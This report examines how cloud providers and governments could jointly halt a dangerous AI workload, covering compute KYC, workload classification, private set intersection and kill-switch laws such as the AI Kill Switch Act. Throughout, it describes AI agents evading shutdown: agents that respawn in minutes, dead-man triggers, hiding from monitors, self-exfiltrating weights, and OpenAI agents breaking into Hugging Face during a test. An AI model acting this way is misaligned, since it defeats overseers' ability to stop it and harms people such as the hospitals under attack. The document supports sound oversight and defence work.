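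Google then has to decide whether to believe the message. Anyone who could forge such a message could shut down a competitor at three clouds at once, or threaten to do so for ransom. The usual protections are a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a call back to a number that the two companies exchanged beforehand. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, one question an emergency order has to answer is how to contact whoever controls a switch, and a list of contacts is easy to prepare. A signature doesn't help if someone has stolen the key or if the message is genuine but wrong.

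Mistakes are a serious risk because a joint halt would spread one provider's error to the others. When Google wrongly suspended the hosting company Railway, Railway's programs at AWS kept running. Under a joint halt, AWS would have stopped them too. Google could guard against AWS's errors by checking the evidence itself, but a careful check might take hours, and a small agent can return in minutes. Providers could therefore begin with a step that is easy to reverse. Heim and colleagues suggest that they could slow or limit a suspicious workload during further review, much as a bank holds a payment. Google could pause the machines within minutes of a properly signed request from AWS, then check the evidence and release them by the evening if it was unconvincing.

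Halting the parts of a workload in the wrong order can make things worse. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how to shut down AI agents during tests. An agent may have handed work to other agents, scheduled tasks for later or launched programs that continue without it. A program may even be set to begin a task when it stops hearing from the agent, so Lu would disable that program before stopping the agent. Businesses with a standby copy at a second cloud often have a similar arrangement, for ordinary reasons. If AWS acted alone, its halt would start the copy at Google. The providers could avoid this by agreeing to halt at an exact time, say 14:00, so that both halts happen almost simultaneously.

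Lu's shutdown controller has a record of all the work that each agent has started or delegated. No provider has such a record for a workload that spans several clouds. Lu warns that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, and that the shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks. If the workload includes a service that people can't do without, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

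Lu recommends that someone other than whoever carries out a shutdown verify it, by looking for running programs, waiting tasks and permissions that still work. This is fairly easy because a person can check whether a program is still running without understanding what it was trying to do. The check comes after the shutdown so that it doesn't delay an urgent stop. But a successful check covers only what the checker looked at. AWS, Google and Azure could each confirm that their own machines had stopped running the program while a fourth copy ran in the owner's server room. The hospitals would have the best evidence of that copy because they would still be under attack.

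The providers can preserve much of the evidence by copying a machine's disk and memory before deleting anything, but they would all have to agree on this in advance. Someone must also be responsible for deciding when to resume. Lu would allow a restart only with a checked configuration, after a review of any saved instructions or shared memory that the new run would use. Perez regards the staged return of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example of resuming operation based on evidence, which rules on stopping AI barely cover. None of the forty sets of rules Perez surveyed fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

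### Checking who the customer is

The simplest way to recognise a workload at another provider is to recognise its owner. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power carry out similar checks.

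A provider would record the customer's registered name and address, its directors, a unique number such as a tax number, and its general purpose for the computing power. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who really control the company or own at least 25% of it, and check these details against government registers. The aim is to make it harder for one person to appear as three unconnected companies.

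The checks would apply only above a threshold. Egan and Heim first set it at about the computing power used to train GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train. Providers can work out how much computing a customer has used from the chip-hours on its bill, without reading its data. They would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks.

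Egan and Heim chose this threshold because they were mainly concerned with the training of powerful models. It makes sense for that purpose but leaves a large gap for joint halts. The scheme would cover the owner of a huge training run, who needs weeks or months to move it anyway, but miss the small agent that can return in ten minutes. Egan and Heim mention AI agents that behave like computer worms and try to acquire more computing power, and say that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But a provider would have to check every customer to catch an agent that rents one cheap machine.

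Even complete checks at every provider wouldn't be enough, because a provider may know exactly who a customer is without knowing that a competitor has just refused it. Ansari considers KYC straightforward for a single provider and thinks the difficulty is coordination between providers, since a customer that one provider refuses can go to others.

### Recognising the work itself

Providers can also try to tell what a customer's machines are doing, which is called workload classification. A large training run keeps thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside world. A model that answers the public and a weather simulation each have a different pattern. Providers already collect many of these measurements to keep their equipment working.

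Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, but they give reasons to expect worse results in practice. The researchers who tested it mostly ran the workloads themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use, and on only a few kinds and sizes of hardware.

An error rate of 5% may be too high in any case. Suppose a provider has 10,000 large workloads and ten of them are of the kind it is looking for. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those, along with about 500 of the others. That would be tolerable if a flag only led the provider to question the customer, but automatically halting those workloads at three providers would be disastrous. Heim and colleagues would combine the classifier with the customer's own declaration and follow up on doubtful cases.

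Most early tests were also designed for customers who weren't trying to hide anything. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate disguise, but researchers have since begun to. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a test on 152 workloads, of which 59 were training runs disguised as something else. It also cites an earlier method that identified inference (running a finished model) with 87–93% accuracy, but added 1,200–5,300% to the work of the machines it monitored. No provider could accept that overhead for everyday monitoring. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead uses physical signals from the hardware, and also includes disguised training. Its classifier first separates AI from other work, and then training from inference.

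In a joint halt, even with a perfect classifier, Google could tell that a customer is running a large model but not that it is the one AWS halted an hour ago, because hundreds of customers may be doing the same kind of work. Classification can shorten the list of candidates, especially for enormous training runs, but the providers would need some other clue to identify the right one.

Trusted execution environments, which are built into some processors, might one day supply that clue. They keep a program and its data hidden from the provider but can certify chosen facts about them. A customer could use one to prove that its model isn't the one under a halt, without showing anyone the weights. Many current AI chips have them, but Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated such proofs in real use. A provider would also have to require a proof from every customer who might be running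 the halted model, since its owner wouldn't volunteer one.

### Comparing customer lists in private

AWS and Google could look for shared customers by comparing encrypted lists, as in the audit Zhai designed to find shared components. That audit revealed only how many entries matched, but to halt a workload together, the providers would need to know which ones. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that identifies the matching entries and keeps the rest secret. *Private Information Retrieval and Its Applications* (2023) illustrates it with an airline and the US National Security Agency. The agency wants to know whether any of its terrorism suspects is about to board a flight but won't reveal its list, and the airline doesn't want to hand over its full passenger list.

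*Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives a version small enough to follow by hand, in which each side has a single number. Suppose AWS has halted a customer whose tax number is 4127, and wants to know whether a particular customer of Google's is the same company:

1. AWS encrypts 4127 using a method that lets other people do arithmetic on the encrypted number without decrypting it. It sends the result to Google and keeps the key.
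2. Google subtracts its own customer's number, multiplies the answer by a random number that it keeps secret, and sends this back, still encrypted.
3. AWS decrypts the answer. If it is zero, the two numbers are the same.

If Google's customer has the number 4100 and Google's random number is 913, AWS gets 27 × 913 = 24,651. It can't tell which difference and which random number produced this, so it learns only that the customers are different. Google sees only encrypted numbers, so it doesn't learn whether there was a match unless they repeat the exercise with the roles reversed or AWS tells it.

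Real lists have millions of entries, and faster methods exist for them. *DP-PSI* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes one that can handle billions of records. Ordinary private set intersection still reveals which people are on both lists, so this method makes the result inexact enough that neither side can be sure about any one person. That suits the paper's example, in which companies compare customers for joint advertising, but it wouldn't suit a halt, where Google has to be sure about one particular customer. It would be better for AWS to enter only the account it is investigating. Google would compare its whole list with that one account, and the two companies would learn about one shared customer instead of all of them.

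When three or more providers plan a halt, they need to find the customers shared by each pair of them. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2020) distinguishes these pairwise overlaps from the entries common to every list. A customer of AWS and Google who has no account at Azure won't appear in the set common to all three.

The method also depends on accurate entries. "Acme Ltd" and "Acme Limited" don't match, and neither do two subsidiaries with different tax numbers. Private set intersection therefore works best after every provider has carried out the same KYC checks and recorded the same kind of number, and it can't make up for missing checks or numbers.

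Seferis and Fist propose a simpler arrangement for very large workloads. Providers would report these workloads and their owners to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. They argue that this would be easy because there are few providers of that size and they already collect the information. They expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a body and a procedure, although providers might start exchanging information without waiting for an agreement.

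### Privacy, competition and cost

Businesses put their most confidential material in the cloud partly because the provider promises not to look at it. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks they propose need only billing records and general measurements, and would affect only a few large companies. Privacy law mainly protects people and is less strict about data on companies. This reply is good for a training run that costs millions, but much weaker for a scheme that looks for small agents, which would require keeping identity records on every student and hobbyist who rents a machine.

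Sharing such records across borders is even harder. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of to the US government.

Competition law is a more direct obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from making secret agreements about customers. AWS, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), so a company that all three refused would lose access to most of it. Their parent companies also supply, invest in and compete with their cloud customers. A provider might report a rival AI company too readily. Heim and colleagues worry that a provider with a stake in an AI company could instead help it hide a violation.

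Egan and Heim cite a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information on cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns. They want the two agencies to publish similar guidance for computing providers. Such guidance would only partly help, because telling a competitor about an attack is different from agreeing with it to turn a customer away. The companies would face less antitrust risk if they shared the evidence and each made its own decision, or if an independent body decided for all of them. Separate decisions take longer, though, and the delay matters most for the workloads that recover fastest.

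The cost could be large. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. They expect their own scheme to cost far less because it would apply to only a handful of customers at a few rich providers. As with privacy, this depends on the threshold, because the scheme stays cheap and causes few intrusions only if it is limited to slow, expensive workloads. If it also covered fast, cheap ones, its cost and intrusiveness would be closer to those of the banking rules.

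Banking also suggests that rules without enforcement achieve little. American banks had a legal duty to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators didn't enforce it and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. If only one country has rules, customers can also move to providers abroad. Governments set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to address this problem in finance. It sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them. Egan and Heim would like a similar body for computing. Heim and colleagues caution that countries have less reason to cooperate on AI than on organised crime, since some may prefer to attract the business.

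### Two precedents for stopping things together

Internet companies have cooperated before to cut off something that could move between them. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Every day each infected machine calculated a new list of domain names and checked them for instructions. Whoever wrote the worm needed to register only one of those names to control the machines.

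Researchers worked out the formula that the Conficker worm used to generate domain names, so they knew each day's names in advance. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies and organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names before the worm's creators could use them. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day instead of 250, spread over more than 100 national and other domains. The group had no power to compel anyone, so it had to persuade registries around the world to join in. It largely succeeded in keeping the creators from using the names, but this blocked only one channel of communication. The infected computers stayed infected, and later versions of the worm could also pass updates directly from one machine to another.

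Stock exchanges in the United States have binding rules instead. The same share trades on many exchanges, so if one of them paused trading alone, buyers and sellers would go to the others. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, for example, all the exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes. Because the threshold is set in advance, nobody has to persuade the exchanges to stop or judge whether the fall is justified.

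Conficker is the more encouraging case for voluntary action, since competitors in many countries kept up a joint refusal for months. They could do so partly because they lost little revenue by refusing, as hardly any legitimate customer wanted those random-looking names. A provider that halts a paying business loses revenue and may face a lawsuit, so it has more reason to wait for others to go first. The exchanges avoid this problem because the rules bind all of them equally.

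Both groups also knew exactly what to stop. The registries had a list of names, and every exchange uses the same symbol for the same share. Cloud providers have no common label for a customer or a workload. If they agreed to act together, they could halt the workloads of a well-known company such as Anthropic at the same second, because they could all find its accounts. But if nobody had identified an agent's owner, the providers that hadn't detected the agent wouldn't know which machines to switch off.

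## Who could lawfully order several providers to act?

A government order could make providers less reluctant to act together. It could name the customer to all of them, give each a legal reason to search its accounts, and spare them from having to reach an agreement with competitors. No AI law in force clearly provides for such an order, but officials can ask a court for a separate order against each provider or use a law written for another purpose. The US government did the latter in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

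### What existing AI laws allow

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards, international agreements and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and most of those are about stopping a service or its use. For example, California requires a developer to revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for everyone else. Only three laws, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system that is already running. None of the forty covers the servers, chips or electricity that a system depends on, or provides for halting a system at several sites at once.

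The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a stop button or something similar. The people overseeing the system may use it, and a business must suspend its use of a system it has reason to think is dangerous. But no public authority can order anyone to press the button. The authorities' powers concern whether a product may stay on the market. If a system breaks the rules, the national authority gives the company responsible up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, and acts itself only if the company doesn't.

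The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could work well against a model like Claude, because Anthropic would have to stop offering it in the EU through every cloud, but it would do little about a model whose weights are already public.

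The AI Act requires companies to inform one another about dangerous systems, but Perez points out that each duty applies only between two neighbouring parties, such as a business and its supplier. Nobody has to coordinate a halt or confirm that the system has stopped.

South Korea has a more direct power. The head of any central government agency can tell a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use a switch it doesn't have. Two agencies could also approach different companies about the same incident, and the law doesn't put either agency in charge. The law doesn't mention servers, so a cloud company could dispute whether it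 had to obey. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, a process too slow for an emergency.

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national ones. After a serious incident, developers and providers of AI systems must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also demand a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. But like the others, it is written for the companies that make and supply AI systems, and has no procedure for stopping copies at several hosts.

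If a generative AI service from outside mainland China breaks China's 2023 rules, the rules direct the internet regulator to notify other bodies, which take technical measures against the service. These measures would presumably block access from China and leave the service running elsewhere.

The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and its government has rejected a proposal for powers to shut data centres. Those powers would have applied to the infrastructure, unlike any of the laws above.

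California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but neither state's law lets the officials who receive the reports stop anything. A US presidential order of June 2026 gave AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead. A week later, the government had Anthropic's models withdrawn without involving any of the five.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

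The sponsor's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or operates a larger system that includes one.
- It makes the technology available to others, for example through an API or a hosted service.
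- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Anthropic would presumably meet all three. The translation company's revenue is far too small for it to qualify, even though its quoting agent includes Claude. The bill also exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

A cloud company that only rents machines to an AI developer is probably not covered, because the developer operates the model and offers it to the public. A provider that sells someone else's model through its own catalogue, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock, may be covered. AWS makes Claude available through a hosted service and arguably operates a system that includes it. If Bedrock's revenue from Claude passed $500 million a year, AWS could be covered for those sales. But the bill refers to the technology "of such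 covered entity", and AWS could reply that Claude belongs to Anthropic. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the duty as one for developers.

The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It might try to add companies that only rent out machines, but those companies could argue in court that this goes beyond what Congress intended.

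Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power or moving an essential service to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

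The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
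- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lost control of the system, for instance because it pursued a goal they hadn't intended or gained access to its own weights without permission.

The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check this itself, for example by inspecting the site.

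This procedure suits a model that its developer controls. An order to Anthropic would stop Claude on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure without separate orders to those providers. The procedure is much weaker if copies run on machines the developer doesn't control. The bill treats a model's access to its own weights as an emergency, but if the model then copied itself to a rented server, the company renting out the server would probably have no duty to act.

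The Brown University scenario exposes a similar gap. The firm running the rogue agent probably earns too little to be covered, while the developer that licensed the model is covered but can't control the agent. The rules might force developers to keep a remote switch in licensed copies, but that would greatly change how they sell models, and a hostile agent might disable the switch.

The bill may not cover the incident that preceded it. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while this attack began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test had ended once the agents reached the open internet, but arguing over this during an emergency could delay the response.

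### Review and penalties

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. If the department halted a model by mistake and the developer filed its request at the deadline, the developer might not get an answer until a week after the order. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Perez adds that the order would have no expiry date and no stated conditions for resuming service.

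The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the fine. But one that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more than the fine. The Attorney General's power to seek a court order would probably matter more to that company, since ignoring a judge can have consequences beyond a daily fine.

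### California's attempts

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to regulating cloud companies. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derived versions they controlled. In some circumstances, it would also have required operators of computing clusters, the large groups of connected machines that AI companies use, to be able to carry out a shutdown. But Perez doesn't count it as giving officials power over a running system. AWS and Google might each have had to build a shutdown mechanism, but nobody would have had the authority to make them use both mechanisms at once.

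On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order called for recommendations but didn't create a shutdown power. Newsom appointed four experts to advise on the recommendations, including on whether companies should have to build an emergency shutoff (Governor of California (2026), *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

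The resulting report, released on 18 November, recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and that companies have independently verified plans for carrying one out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on a shutdown law.

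The governor's announcement mentions AI companies and their models but not the cloud providers that host them. If the new law also leaves out those providers, it will have much the same gap as the federal bill.

Congress might also limit what California can do. The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown orders, but the bill might weaken a shutdown law that relied on new reporting duties. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter rules. The new text had not appeared by late November. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to two other recent kill-switch proposals, a Senate bill (S. 5417) and one from Representative Kean.

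### An order addressed to the infrastructure

Perez proposes filling the gap with emergency orders. The agency that oversees an AI system could order infrastructure companies to interrupt a specified activity, but only to prevent serious and imminent harm. The orders could go to cloud providers, companies that host models, and services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency would need evidence of more than a general risk, but it would not have to wait until people had died.

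Each order would identify what must stop and limit the disruption to other customers. It would give reasons and specify the conditions for resuming and who decides whether they have been met. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review. Suppose an agent is attacking hospitals from accounts at AWS, Google and Azure. The agency could name the three accounts and order all three providers to pause them at 14:00 and save the logs. The order could lapse after three days unless the agency renewed it.

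The power would achieve little if the companies could not carry out the order. In 35 of the incidents Perez studied, which involved autonomous AI systems, a stop would have been possible but was missing. In 30 of them, the missing element was technology and not legal authority. The group is small and includes many vehicles and robots, but it supports Perez's view that companies should have to build and maintain their switches before an emergency. Perez also wants a plan, agreed before the system goes into use, that binds everyone whose help a stop would require.

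Someone would still have to be in charge. A single agency could set the timing and check that every copy had stopped, but it would need working contacts at every company and enough expertise to judge the evidence. Splitting the job between one agency for AI developers and another for cloud providers would recreate the coordination problem inside the government.

The table compares the main laws and proposals.

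| Law or proposal | Status | Who could order a halt | Who would have to act | Does it cover a company that only rents out machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | National authorities and the Commission, but only over market availability | Developers and suppliers | No |
| South Korea's emergency shutdown | In force | The head of any central agency | Developers, providers and users | Not expressly |
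| Vietnam's AI law | In force | State agencies | Developers and providers | Not expressly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Large companies that operate a model and offer it to others | Probably not |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Nobody; it required only the ability to stop | Developers and some cluster operators | In some circumstances |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Not yet a bill | The state | AI companies | Not mentioned in the governor's announcement |
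| Perez's infrastructure orders | Academic proposal | The agency overseeing the system | Cloud providers, model hosts and tool services | Yes |

### The case for a legal power, and its dangers

Politicians and officials already pressure providers without a dedicated law, as Senator Lieberman did over WikiLeaks. The government has not published its written June 2026 directive to Anthropic or stated the directive's legal basis. A law with published conditions and a right of review could restrain officials as well as empower them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

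A legal order would probably also reduce the competition problem, because providers that each obey an official are not agreeing with one another to refuse a customer. It wouldn't remove the problem, since officials would often depend on evidence from providers that compete with the customer. If officials gave reasons for the order, the customer could at least respond to them.

The same power would be dangerous if a government wanted to silence a newspaper or a political opponent. WikiLeaks survived because some hosts refused to drop it when others did. An order that bound every provider in a country would remove that protection, and a review five days later might come after an election or a protest was over. Limiting the power to cases of serious physical harm or attacks on computer systems would help, but a determined government could interpret those terms broadly.

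A mistaken order would also stop every copy at once. Short orders limit this damage, though even a few hours of downtime can be serious for a hospital. The AI Kill Switch Act's idea of moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model could reduce the harm, provided the order didn't also cover the backup.

### Why some customers want to survive an order

Many customers use several providers so that no single company can stop their work. European organisations have another reason, because the three largest providers are American and must obey American law. A German hospital whose records are at AWS could lose access because of a decision in Washington over which German voters and courts had no say. People who want Europe to depend less on foreign technology call this a question of digital sovereignty.

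The June directive made this concern more concrete, because customers outside the United States had no chance to object to it. They lost only two AI models, which many could quickly replace, but an order that cut off their data or machines would do far more harm. A copy with a European provider, or in the hospital's own server room, would let the hospital keep treating patients while governments argued.

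The EU's Data Act encourages this kind of independence. Most of the act has applied since September 2025, and it requires cloud providers to remove contractual and technical obstacles to leaving. From January 2027, providers generally can't charge customers for switching, including for transferring their data out. The act is mainly meant to increase competition, but it also lowers the cost of preparing for a cut-off.

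It could help the owner of a harmful workload in the same way, though probably not by much. A small agent can already move in minutes for almost nothing, and the owner of a very large model is short of chips, not money for data transfer. Ordinary businesses with a lot of data have the most to gain, and their workloads rarely need to be halted in an emergency. Making it harder to switch providers would therefore burden every customer in order to stop a few dangerous workloads.

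The conflict is greater over who must obey a foreign order. An American agency can give orders to AWS and could probably make it stop machines it runs in Ireland. It has much less power over a French company such as OVH, which is why a European hospital might keep a copy of its workload there. That copy would offer no protection from the American government if OVH immediately obeyed every American order, but if OVH ignored them all, the owner of an agent that was attacking hospitals could keep it running there.

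Governments could agree that a European authority must approve an American order before it applies to a European provider. That check would catch some abuses and mistakes, and the delay would matter little for a training run that needs weeks to move. But even a six-hour review would be far too slow for an agent that can restart in ten minutes. As a compromise, providers could be allowed to pause a workload for a few hours at a foreign government's request, but need an order from their own government to go further. A customer such as a hospital could get an exemption in advance, since even a few hours might be too long for it.

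Any such agreement would cover only the countries that joined it. A workload's owner could look for a provider in a country that hadn't joined, or use their own machines there. Officials would then have to ask that country's government for help. If that failed, they would have to settle for blocking access to the workload from their own country.
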